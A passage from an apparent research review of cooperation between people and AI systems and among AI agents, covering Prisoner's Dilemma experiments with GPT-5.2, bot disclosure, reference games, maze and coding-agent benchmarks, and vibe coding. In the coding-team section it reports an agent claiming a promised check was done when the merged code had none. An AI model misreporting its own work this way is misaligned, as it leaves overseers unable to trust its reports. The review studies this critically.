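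But the players saw only the group's total after each round, and couldn't tell who had given what. They contributed about as much whether the bot gave everything or nothing, so it is not surprising that a label didn't change their contributions either. The paper acknowledges this and limits its conclusion to groups in which nobody can see what each member gives. It also cites an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), who did find a machine penalty when people believed that all their partners were machines. Here, having two other people in the group may have been enough for players to keep following the usual rules of fairness.

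### A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2

In both of those games, people couldn't talk to the language model as they normally would. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let 234 people talk to their partners while playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some knew they were playing with GPT-5.2, and the rest played with each other.

In each round, both players earn 30 points if they cooperate and 17 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 37 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the partner does. But each round has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts five rounds on average and a betrayed partner has time to retaliate.

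A partner who plays grim trigger cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game. With this partner, you can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points if you always cooperate. If you always defect, you can expect 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of the next four, or 105 in all. Cooperating is therefore the better choice with this partner, but not with one who always defects. With that partner, you can expect 5 × 17 = 85 points if you always defect, but only 4 × 17 = 68 if you play grim trigger, because you get nothing in the first round.

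If p is the chance that your partner plays grim trigger, and 1 − p the chance that they always defect, grim trigger is the better choice for you when

150p + 68(1 − p) > 105p + 85(1 − p)

A player does better by starting to cooperate if they put the chance of a cooperative partner, p, above 17/62, or about 27%. The calculation is the same whether the partner is a person or a machine. The label can still matter, because people may be less confident that a machine will cooperate, or may care less about what it earns. A chat can help by raising p.

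Everyone played seven games. People with an AI partner played each game with a new copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of earlier games. One group could not chat with the AI, one could chat for three minutes before each game, and one could chat for up to two minutes before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round.

| | AI, no chat | AI, one chat per game | AI, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
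|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 72 | 54 | 54 |
| Rounds in which participants cooperated | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| Estimated strategy: always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other strategies | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

One chat per game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it almost no further. The increase came from changes in people's behavior. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, with or without a chat, while people without a chat did so 58% of the time. When cooperation broke down in games without a chat, the person had defected first in all but 0.4% of cases.

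With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to three points in the last three games. Everyone knew when their partner was a machine, but there was no sign that they cooperated less with machines.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, however. GPT-5.2 was also a more cooperative partner than most people, and people's response to that cooperation could hide a small reluctance to cooperate with machines. The chats differed in length, since people had only 40 seconds to talk to each other. The researchers also ran the two groups that chatted with the AI in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham. Differences between the students could explain a gap of eight points, though they are unlikely to explain a rise of 35.

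Anwar and Georgalos write that the machine penalty "disappears" with communication, but they had no group of people who played each other without chatting, so they can't show that there was a penalty without it. If such a group had cooperated 60% of the time, the penalty would have been 11 points; at 40%, there would have been none. In the earlier experiment between people that they took as their model, players who could not chat cooperated only 26% of the time. But that experiment sometimes misreported a player's move, which makes cooperation riskier. By the same kind of calculation, p has to exceed 40% there, so the 26% can't be used in place of the missing group's rate.

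### Tit-for-tat with people, unconditional cooperation with the AI

People may have cooperated differently with GPT-5.2 than with other people. The researchers estimated which strategies best matched people's moves. With chat before every round, 40% of people with a human partner fitted tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move, compared with none of those playing with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation fitted 40% of people playing with GPT-5.2 and 15% of those with a human partner.

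If this is right, people hold each other to account but go along with machines, which is nearly the opposite of what a machine penalty would suggest. People could then cooperate equally with humans and machines while seeing them differently, since someone who never retaliates may trust the partner completely or may not think a machine is worth punishing.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves until someone defects. Only 16% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection in the same game, compared with 28.5% of the rounds between people. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. The drop in tit-for-tat was significant (p = 0.001), but the rise in unconditional cooperation was not (p = 0.062). More than half of the people with an AI partner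 still fitted a strategy that responds to the partner's moves.

The chat figures have a similar problem because they combine what people wrote with what GPT-5.2 wrote. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The model made nearly all of those threats. In the group that chatted before every round, the researchers' counts imply about 560 sets of messages containing a threat, of which people wrote about 14, so most of the empty threats must have been the model's. An AI partner that threatens punishment and then relents would also give people less reason to play tit-for-tat.

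People did write somewhat differently to GPT-5.2 than to each other. In the chats before each round, they discussed the payoffs in 14% of chats with the model and 5.5% of chats with another person. Chats between people were often only two words long. The difference may have arisen because the model sent long messages about strategy and people replied similarly.

### The dilemma over disclosure

If labelling a partner as a machine does lower cooperation, a designer could get better results by hiding the label. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this with a bot that had learned to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*). The bot was better than real people at getting players to cooperate, but only when the players thought it was human.

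The games lasted 50 rounds, so people had plenty of time to discover that the bot would cooperate. The researchers had hoped that this experience would change how they treated it, but it did not. Talal Rahwan, a senior author, told Scientific American that "people just stuck to their prejudice." In a further experiment, the researchers told players that the data suggested they would do better to treat the bot as if it were human, but this had no effect either.

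The players' stubbornness may have been partly self-fulfilling. According to Speech Technology's *The Dilemma of AI Transparency*, the bot tried to cooperate at first but changed its strategy if its partner kept defecting. If people defected early because of the label, they would have met a less cooperative bot and could have taken its behavior as proof that they were right. When a partner adapts, a label can change behavior on both sides, so only the first few rounds show the effect of the label by itself.

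Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe the result as a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency. In their example, a help-desk bot could solve a customer's problem at once, but the customer prefers to wait for a person. Hiding the bot's identity would save everyone time but deceive the customer. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Lawmakers increasingly agree. Dvorak and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires transparency about content from generative AI, and warn that disclosure may have drawbacks of its own unless people also come to trust these systems more.

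Hiding the label could also do harm beyond the conversation itself. Karpus and colleagues worry that people who can never be sure whether they are dealing with a machine might start to treat other people as they treat machines. Dvorak and colleagues found no sign of this when they did not tell participants whether they were dealing with a person or a machine, but each of their games was a single decision, and years of dealing with disguised bots might have a different effect.

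More recent results suggest that designers may not have to choose between disclosing that a partner is an AI and getting people to cooperate with it. Anwar and Georgalos told people that their partner was an AI, and those who could chat with it still cooperated in about 85% of rounds. A language model designed to be fair also roughly matched human partners when it was disclosed as an AI. Neither result shows that disclosure doesn't reduce cooperation, because Anwar and Georgalos had no group that believed GPT-5.2 was a person. But designers can apparently increase cooperation by letting people talk to the system and making it behave well.

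### When the label matters

The clearest evidence that a label matters more when the players' interests conflict comes from Karpus and colleagues' Trust game. First players, who could not exploit their AI partner, trusted it like a person, but second players, who could exploit the same AI, did so. The contrast between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt is less certain. The drop was 13 points in the first and 6 in the second, but with about 100 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Dvorak and colleagues found that a smaller drop can remain when interests coincide, at least if people find the machine hard to predict.

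Anwar and Georgalos showed that a chat makes people cooperate much more with an AI, but the idea that it helps more with AI partners than with human ones is an inference from other experiments. They cite work by Crandall and colleagues (2018), in which ready-made messages roughly doubled cooperation and brought mixed pairs close to the level of human pairs, and a 2025 experiment in which communication increased cooperation with language models in one-shot games. Both results fit the idea that communication closes the gap between mixed and human pairs. A proper test would compare human and AI partners, with and without chat, in the same game.

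None of these experiments ran the same game both once and repeatedly under both labels, so the contrast between one-shot and repeated games is inferred from separate studies, and they disagree. The drops in Karpus and colleagues' and Dvorak and colleagues' experiments came from single decisions, and they might fade as people get to know their partner. The public goods game and the games with GPT-5.2 showed no clear penalty over repeated rounds, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found one that lasted for 50 rounds. Their bot was older and their players could see each move it made, and either difference could explain the penalty.

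Evidence from economic games suggests that labelling a partner as a machine should do little harm in reference games, because these games are repeated, depend on communication and give both partners the same goal. The tangram experiment by Jones and colleagues supports this, since its mixed pairs did far worse than human pairs even when most players took GPT-5 for a person. The main reason for doubt is Corti and Gillespie's result. If people ask fewer questions when something goes wrong because they know their partner is a machine, a mixed pair could lose accuracy that two people would have recovered. Some human matchers in the basket experiment did stop asking questions, but the AI director had already answered several badly, so their experience of the model could explain this as well as any belief about machines. Running the basket task under Cazalets and colleagues' four conditions, and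 counting repairs in each, would show how much of the drop in questions is due to the label.

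## Do AI systems coordinate with each other?

Human attitudes to machines cannot cause problems between two AI systems, so AI pairs are a useful test of the other explanations. If language models cannot build common ground, two copies of one model should do badly together, because neither has a human partner who could build it for both. If mixed pairs fail because people and models see the task differently, two copies should do well, and better than two different models. The explanation based on practice partners makes a similar prediction for self-play agents, and their Overcooked scores are consistent with it.

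When two copies of the same model are tested together, failure is stronger evidence than success, because copies that understand each other may have grounded their descriptions or may just have used and understood the same words anyway.

In the two main reference games, copies of GPT-5.2 became less accurate at placing baskets, while copies of GPT-5 became almost perfect at choosing tangrams.

### Why the two reference games disagree

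| | Basket game | Tangram game |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5, low reasoning |
| Items | 12 baskets, which the matcher saw among 18 | 10 tangrams |
| Times each item came up | 4 | 5 |
| Roles | Fixed | Swapped after every description |
| Messages | Free chat | One description, no reply |
| Feedback | After all 12 baskets | After every description |
| Instructions | Detailed rules for communicating | Same as for people, plus notes on format |
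| Accuracy, first to last round or block | 92% to 77% | 56% to 99% |
| Length, first to last | 1,355 to 1,384 words per round | 58 to 56 words per description |

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards for a pact. In both games, the copies reused much of their wording and hardly shortened it. Jones and colleagues count rising accuracy and overlap in wording as signs of a pact, while Zeng and colleagues also expect effort to fall. By Zeng and colleagues' stricter standard, the tangram pairs had no pacts either, at least until Jones and colleagues told them to be brief.

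The difference in accuracy is real, but the tangram game was easier in several ways. It showed the director one target at a time, so the director could not lose its place, as the basket director sometimes did. Tangram players also learned after each description which figure it had meant, so they had a record of descriptions paired with the right answers. Basket players got feedback only at the end of the round, and their instructions then said it was about different baskets. Swapping roles may also have helped, since each copy had to interpret descriptions as well as write them, but neither team tested this.

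A pair's starting score also limits how much it can improve. A basket pair that begins at 92% can gain only one more basket, while a tangram pair that begins at 56% has much more room.

The corrected basket games by Zeng, Paige and colleagues also suggest that the set-up matters. Copies of GPT-5.2 stayed accurate in these games, even though they still chatted freely about twelve baskets.

### Follow-up games with reasoning and other models

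The table gives the round-by-round results of Zeng and colleagues' own follow-up games, as the percentage of baskets in the right place.

| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 copies, original set-up (18 pairs) | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 copies, simple prompt | 100 | 83 | 83 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 copies, low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
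| GPT-5.2 copies, medium reasoning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 copies, high reasoning | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 62 |

Every row after the first comes from one or two games, and in a single game one misplaced basket lowers accuracy by eight points. The copies with low or medium reasoning never fell below 92%, so reasoning may have prevented the decline. But the original 77% is an average over 18 pairs, some of which probably finished above 90% without any reasoning. Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily. That is a harsh standard for pairs that started at 92% or 100%, since they had little or no room to improve. Their view is better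 supported by the fact that the copies' exchanges did not get shorter. With reasoning on, the copies still used between 1,134 and 1,809 words in the last round.

All four combinations of different models finished below the average for copies of GPT-5.2, but Zeng and colleagues did not pair Gemini or Claude with a copy of itself. Claude would have done badly with its own copy too if it was bad at this game or at following a prompt written with GPT-5.2 in mind.

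### Success without pacts

Copies of a model can succeed at a reference game without using anything they have learned about each other. Wang and colleagues tested for this by splicing together rounds from unrelated pairs. Where possible, they chose rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.

The researchers' program found only 14 shared expressions across 21 spliced human pairs, and 13 of those pairs had none. It found 815 across 20 spliced pairs of GPT-5 agents, and their turns contained shared wording about as often as those of real pairs.

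GPT-5 put everything its partner needed into each message, so the partner didn't have to remember anything. Its long description of a three-pronged crown would help a stranger find the piece, while a short label like "the batman" might not. The method works, but the pair needs a full description every time. When people described a piece for the second time, their average fell from 29 words to 15, while the agents' average fell only from 72 to 69.

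People had already halved their descriptions at their first chance to form a pact, which answers the possible objection that agents had fewer chances. Agent pairs met each piece only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people, because the researchers ended a session as soon as a director gave away a piece's label.

The splicing test probably exaggerates the contrast between people and agents. The agents all played with boards from the same human session, and each spliced pair described exactly the same piece. The researchers matched human rounds only by the piece's outline, so the color or size could differ, which would make strangers' descriptions less alike. Real human pairs also played 78 rounds on average, while spliced ones had fewer than ten, so the real pairs had far more chances to repeat an expression. For the agents, the estimated odds of shared wording were 1.26 times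 as high in real pairs as in spliced ones (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.61), which is compatible with either no effect of shared history or a modest one.

### Two halves of a maze

Long descriptions work when one partner can see everything that matters, but they help less when each partner has half the information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) set up the second situation by giving two models maps of the same six-by-six maze, each with about half the squares hidden. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The models had to agree on every move but could communicate however they liked.

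The researchers tested 32 models in three conditions: alone with the full maze, alone with both half-maps, and paired with a copy, each holding one half-map. The second condition controls for the added difficulty of combining two maps. About a third of the models did worse with both half-maps than with the full maze. Almost all of them did worse still with a copy, so combining the maps doesn't fully explain their difficulty.

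The score is the fraction of the distance to the goal that a pair covered. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair ends two steps from the goal, it scores (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75. Copies of OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.88, copies of GPT-4.1 0.55, and copies of GPT-4.1 mini 0.39.

One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 is an example of failed grounding. The first copy gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mismatch. The second copy then reported a wall at (1,2), where the path was clear in the first copy's view. The first copy accepted this, apologized and gave up a good move.

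These two copies did not share a convention for coordinates even though they were the same model, so similar partners still need grounding. But the same experiment counts against the claim that models can't ground at all. o3 opened one game by explaining how it numbered the rows and columns, listing what it could see, and asking about the squares it couldn't. GPT-4.1 mini did little more in its opening than suggest comparing the squares around the start. Across a large sample of games, pairs that did more to establish this kind of shared understanding got further, even after the researchers allowed for model family and the length of the route. This is a correlation, and better models may simply be good at both.

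These experiments paired models with their own copies as well as with each other, a comparison missing from the basket follow-ups. The odds of any conflict were 40% lower between copies than between different models, but copies did not always get further. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.48, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.68 or 0.86, depending on which one started. Most pairs of a strong and a weak model scored somewhere between the two models' scores with copies. Among the exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, which scored about 0.3 together and slightly more with copies, but that difference is within the margin of error. In the mazes, a partner's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it was the same model.

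### Two coding agents against one

Programmers often divide a job and then combine their work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two AI agents the same codebase and asked each to add a different feature. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent attempted both features.

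On 652 tasks, pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent alone. Letting the agents message each other did not significantly change their success rate, although they used up to a fifth of their steps for messaging.

The messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29% of cases, compared with 51% otherwise. But code that merges cleanly can still fail. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use.

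The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% of the failures to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly said what it was doing but its partner carried on as if it weren't. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported it as done, but the merged code contained no such check. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes one clear failure, in which an agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

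These failures resemble the grounding problems in reference games, where agents also sent the right kinds of message but did not act on what those messages had established. Khatua and colleagues suggest that the agents also failed because developers train models to check claims before relying on them, but an agent here couldn't see its partner's copy of the code and had to trust what its partner said about it.

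However, the comparison puts the pairs at a disadvantage, because the single agent could read both feature descriptions and run all of its code together, while each partner saw one description and could not test the combined result. Some of the gap therefore comes from dividing the work, which would also hinder two people. Khatua and colleagues contrast their agents with human teams, but they did not have any people do these tasks.

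In a test of larger teams on 46 easier tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each agent added its own feature, some of that fall would be expected because more agents had to succeed. If the agents' chances are independent, a 69% success rate for pairs means each agent succeeds about 83% of the time. Three such agents would all succeed about 57% of the time, and four about 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

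Results on newer models are more mixed. *TeamBench* (2026) gives each member of a team a separate role with its own tools and workspace. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 38% of tasks as a team and 36% alone, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working as a team. Models that did well alone mostly gained little or lost a few points. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since a model that was unlucky when working alone will tend to score higher on a second attempt.

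A second agent can also help by doing some of the physical work. In *MECoBench* (2026), models controlled agents in simulated environments. Most models did better with a second agent on tasks that one agent could have done alone, but they had more difficulty when the task forced the agents to depend on each other.

The latest tests still show that teamwork is a separate skill from solving problems alone. *SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) divided the evidence and the authority to approve a change among four or five agents. The teams completed the review and approval process far more often than they produced code that passed the tests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scores models only on problems they can solve alone with full information. General ability predicted much of how well they worked with others, but models of nearly equal ability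 differed by up to 11 points.

### When it helps to be alike

In the coding tasks, two agents often duplicated each other's work. Partners who think alike risk doing this, but in other tasks they need to think alike. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested these cases separately by asking 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a color or a positive number. Some had no reason to match anyone. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner of their own kind, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

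| | Two people | Two copies of a model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

If a model names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time, two independent copies will give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They will succeed 68% of the time when the goal is to match but only 32% of the time when the goal is to differ, because consistent answers make a match more likely.

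The models adapted their answers to the task rather than just repeating their habits. When they only had to name a number, they chose 1 6% of the time, but when their answers had to match, they chose it 79% of the time, evidently because it was an obvious choice for matching. They also tried to give different answers when differing was rewarded, and they often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure answer. But a copy that reasons in the same way may well arrive at the same obscure answer.

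Players who need to give different answers can usually do so by choosing at random, since two players who each pick one of 100 cities this way will match only 1% of the time. The models were bad at choosing at random without help. When the researchers had them write a long list of answers first and then pick one at random, copies of the same model matched 12% of the time.

Similar choices can lead to worse results outside such games. In the researchers' example, two firms use AI to screen job applicants, and each program reads either CVs or cover letters. If both read the same type of document, they make the same mistakes. Highly productive workers then make up 69% of those hired, compared with 73% if the programs read different types.

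Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a task in which players share a goal but should not all act alike. Each player in a group submits a number without communicating with the others, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. The researchers compared groups of 2 to 17 models with human groups from a 2011 experiment, and no group included both models and humans.

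Suppose three players' total is 30 too high. If each subtracts 30, the total falls by 90 and ends up 60 too low. They would do better to subtract 10 each, or to have one player subtract all 30. On average, human groups corrected 77% of the error in the next round and model groups corrected 139% of it. An error of 100 would therefore shrink to 23 in a human group, but become 39 in the opposite direction in a model group.

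In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer people to coordinate. No model did this. Human groups also got faster from game to game, while the models hardly improved.

In groups of two or three that were told only "too high" or "too low", every model needed fewer rounds than people did. The models fell behind mainly when they were told the exact size of the error, which helped people a great deal. The models were also fairly old, and included Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

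Groups that mixed different models did no better than groups of copies, even though copies sometimes submitted identical numbers. Some players needed to adjust their numbers while others kept theirs, and the models' different habits did not produce that split. Maini and colleagues then trained a smaller model to keep its number more often. Groups did best with versions that kept their number some of the time, rather than always or never.

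### From AI pairs to mixed pairs

Khatua and colleagues theorize that agents need the same basic abilities to cooperate with people as with each other. If so, developers could improve mixed pairs by training and testing models with each other, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. But so far, good results between copies of a model have been a poor predictor of results in mixed pairs. Jones and colleagues' humanlike prompt worked well between copies of GPT-5 but helped mixed pairs only slightly.

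In matching games, copies of a model can match each other by settling on the same obvious answer, but that answer may not be obvious to a person. In Dvorak and colleagues' planet game, the 2023 version of ChatGPT rarely chose the planet that most people chose. When Ballestero and colleagues told some of their models that the partner was "another person", the models' reasoning mentioned a human partner more often, but copies matched each other about as often as before. This doesn't show whether their answers moved closer to what people would say.

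Newer models may depend less on having a copy as a partner. Programs written independently by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 worked well together in Overcooked. Chirra and colleagues also tested coding agents in Yokai, a cooperative card game, where they did well even in versions where agents trained by self-play failed. Less capable models did worse, both with copies and with independently written partners. However, these models wrote their programs in advance and did not have to reach an understanding with a partner in conversation. The newest model in the reference games, GPT-5.5, played only with copies of itself.

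Failures that occur when copies of an AI system work together probably carry over to work with people more often than successes do. If an agent habitually reports work it hasn't done, a person can only make up for that by checking everything. Other failures might be easier for a person to catch. For example, if an agent reported a wall where the person could see a clear path, the person might ask which coordinate was the row.

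## Does it matter which partner leads?

Among Zeng and colleagues' mixed pairs, accuracy fell steeply when the AI directed but hardly changed when the person did. That suggests mixed pairs may do better when the person leads, but leading can mean different things. A partner can describe the goal, judge whether a result is good enough, or introduce new material for the other to work with. Someone who orders a logo describes the goal and judges the drafts, while the designer introduces most of the ideas. In their basket task, the director only described the goal, because the software judged the result and neither partner could add a basket.

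### Redrawing a picture in code

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, separated describing the goal from judging the result. "Vibe coding" means telling an AI system in ordinary language what you want and letting it write the code. The researchers ran 20 experiments with 737 people, 120 of whom only rated the results. The aim was always to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a cat or a penguin, in SVG, a kind of code that a browser displays as a drawing. A typical round had three steps:

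1. A selector compares the newest drawing with the previous one and keeps whichever looks more like the original picture.
2. An instructor compares that drawing with the original and writes an instruction.
3. GPT-5, which can't see the original, rewrites the code to follow the instruction.

Each chain ran for 15 rounds. In the human-led chains, 49 people took turns, each doing both the selecting and the instructing. In the AI-led chains, GPT-5 did both. Other people then rated how similar the drawings were to the originals.

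The two kinds of chain started at about the same level. By the last three rounds, the human-led chains averaged about 2.7 and the AI-led chains about 1.7. The human-led drawings had improved by 23%, while the AI-led ones had got worse. Ten people who each worked through whole chains alone did about as well, so the human-led chains' advantage did not come from a group of people pooling their talents.

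GPT-5 wrote the code in every chain, so a "human-led" chain is really a mixed pair, and an "AI-led" chain is two copies of GPT-5 working together. The mixed pair won here, unlike in the tangram game. The experiments had no all-human pairs, so they can't show whether a human programmer would have followed the instructions better than GPT-5 did.

### Short corrections and long descriptions

People's instructions averaged 18 words and GPT-5's averaged 755. People used words such as "make", "body" and "head" for every animal and mostly said what to change. GPT-5 described the animal in detail, including its fur, the lighting and the color gradients. Even if a long description of a cat is accurate, the code writer can't tell from it which of the drawing's faults to fix first.

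The drawings still got worse over the rounds when the researchers limited GPT-5 to 10, 20 or 30 words per instruction, so length alone was not the problem. These short instructions also still contained a larger share of descriptive words than people's did. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 used a different strategy from people, describing the target instead of guiding the next change.

The prompts may have encouraged that strategy. In the first round, GPT-5 was asked to describe the picture "in detail". Later, it was asked for words that would make the drawing more similar to the original, but never what was wrong with the drawing. The background text in every prompt also called the instructions "descriptions".

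GPT-5 also had less information than people did. It saw the original as a picture but the current drawing only as code, so it had to work out what the drawing looked like. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran ten chains in which GPT-5 saw the drawing instead of the code, and ten in which it saw both. Neither set improved over the rounds, and Hu and colleagues conclude that limited access to information doesn't explain the failure. But the chains with only the drawing didn't decline either, and they finished 0.59 points below the human-led chains, compared with 1.01 in the main experiment. Seeing the drawing may have helped, though the chains with both the drawing and the code finished 1.25 points below.

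In another version, the selector explained its choice and suggested improvements, but this didn't help either. But in both published examples of this feedback, GPT-5 wrote that neither drawing had displayed and that it was choosing the first option as a placeholder, apparently because it had received code instead of pictures. If this happened often, the experiment barely tested whether feedback helps.

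### Swapping the instructor and the selector

The researchers also gave the two jobs to different partners, and ran some chains with no selector, so every new drawing replaced the old one. The table shows average ratings over the last three rounds.

| | Human selector | GPT-5 selector | No selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructor | 2.70 | 2.88 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 instructor | 2.27 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

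The instructor mattered more than the selector. A human instructor raised the score by 1.20 points when GPT-5 selected. When a person instructed, it made no significant difference whether a person or GPT-5 selected (p = 0.08). Hu and colleagues recommend that people set the direction and leave much of the evaluation to AI.

That advice holds only when a person gives the instructions. When GPT-5 gave them, its own selections didn't raise the score, but a human selector raised it by 0.59 points. It isn't clear why GPT-5's selections helped only when a person was instructing. A human instructor may be able to repair a bad choice in the next round, while a GPT-5 instructor may not detect it. GPT-5 may also tend to select drawings that match its own descriptions.

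Taking turns worked less well than dividing the jobs. In another set of chains, the software chose at random whether a person or GPT-5 would do both jobs in each round. The final score was 2.23 when people did 75% of the rounds, 2.02 when they did half and 1.85 when they did a quarter. Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds removed almost half of the human-led chains' advantage, and none of these mixtures improved over time. Hu and colleagues suggest that an AI instruction can send a drawing off course in ways that later human instructors can't fully correct.

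### Why the mixed pair did well here

In this task, the partners establish much of their common ground through the drawing. If someone asks for bigger ears and GPT-5 enlarges the whole head, they can see the misunderstanding at once and correct it in the next instruction. The director in the basket task couldn't see where the matcher had put anything, and Poelitz and colleagues likewise found that their pairs repaired fewer misunderstandings without a shared view.

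The pair also didn't need pacts. From the third round on, GPT-5 received only the latest instruction and the current code, and the instruction usually came from a different person each time. An instruction like "Make the head bigger" makes sense without any shared history. The task therefore didn't require what mixed pairs found hardest in the tangram game, which was settling on a short name and continuing to use it.

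AI pairs lost the advantage they had gained in that game by repeating long descriptions, because repeating a description of a cat, for example, doesn't help fix a bad drawing of one.

Success was also measured differently. Tangram guesses are right or wrong, but in this study people rated how similar two pictures looked. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the pictures on a seven-point scale, its scores were about two points higher than people's and showed no overall difference between the human-led and AI-led drawings. Human raters scored the human-led drawings 0.68 points higher across all rounds. In the early rounds, human raters saw little difference, but GPT-5 scored the AI-led drawings 0.34 points higher.

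GPT-5 rated the drawings about the same whoever led. That doesn't make the human ratings arbitrary, because the drawings could be compared with the original picture, and GPT-5 may have been poor at telling a good copy from a bad one. The AI-led chains may have declined unchecked because GPT-5, which barely distinguished the drawings as a rater, was also the model choosing between them.

### AI critics in other coding tasks

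Two AI systems can improve a visual design together. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) had one model write the code for a web page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticize the displayed page. The code-writing model then turned the criticism into specific changes and revised the page. Over three rounds, the average score rose from 5.24 to 5.69 out of 10 when a small Qwen model wrote the code, and from 7.58 to 8.05 when Sonnet 4.5 did every job. When the small model revised its page without any criticism, its score rose by only 1.5%.

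This critic had to find faults in a page it could see, which GPT-5 was not prompted to do in the animal experiment. But an AI judge also supplied the scores. In 200 comparisons where people had preferred one page to another, the judge agreed with them 69.5% of the time and chose the other page 22%. The judge is a reasonable substitute for human opinion, but the gains could be smaller if people rated the pages.

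Results with SVG drawings are mixed. *IntroSVG* (2026) found that drawings by general models such as Grok-4 scored better on a statistical measure of image quality after cycles of generating, criticizing and refining. *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs* (Perlman, Beetham and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit with two small Qwen3.5 models. When these models copied a picture and could rewrite the whole drawing up to ten times, only 11% of the final versions displayed at all, compared with 63% of single attempts. The drawings that did display were about as close to the original as before. The researchers think that small models have trouble connecting a fault they can see to the code that causes it.

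The decline in the AI-led chains does not always happen when AI systems guide each other. It seems to depend on the model, what it can see and whether it is prompted to find faults.

### Who introduces new material in a story

All the instructors had to copy a picture, so they had no reason to invent anything. Storytelling is a better test of who introduces new material. Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, compared 36 stories by two people, 97 by a person and a model, and 80 by two copies of a model. All the writers had the same instructions, to continue where their partner had left off, and each took ten turns of about 27 words. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

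The researchers measured novelty and uptake with surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is to a language model. A word that the model gives a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a one-in-eight chance has 3 bits. They used a separate model, Gemma, to calculate S, the average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word) in a turn:

Novelty = S(turn, given the story so far) − S(turn on its own)

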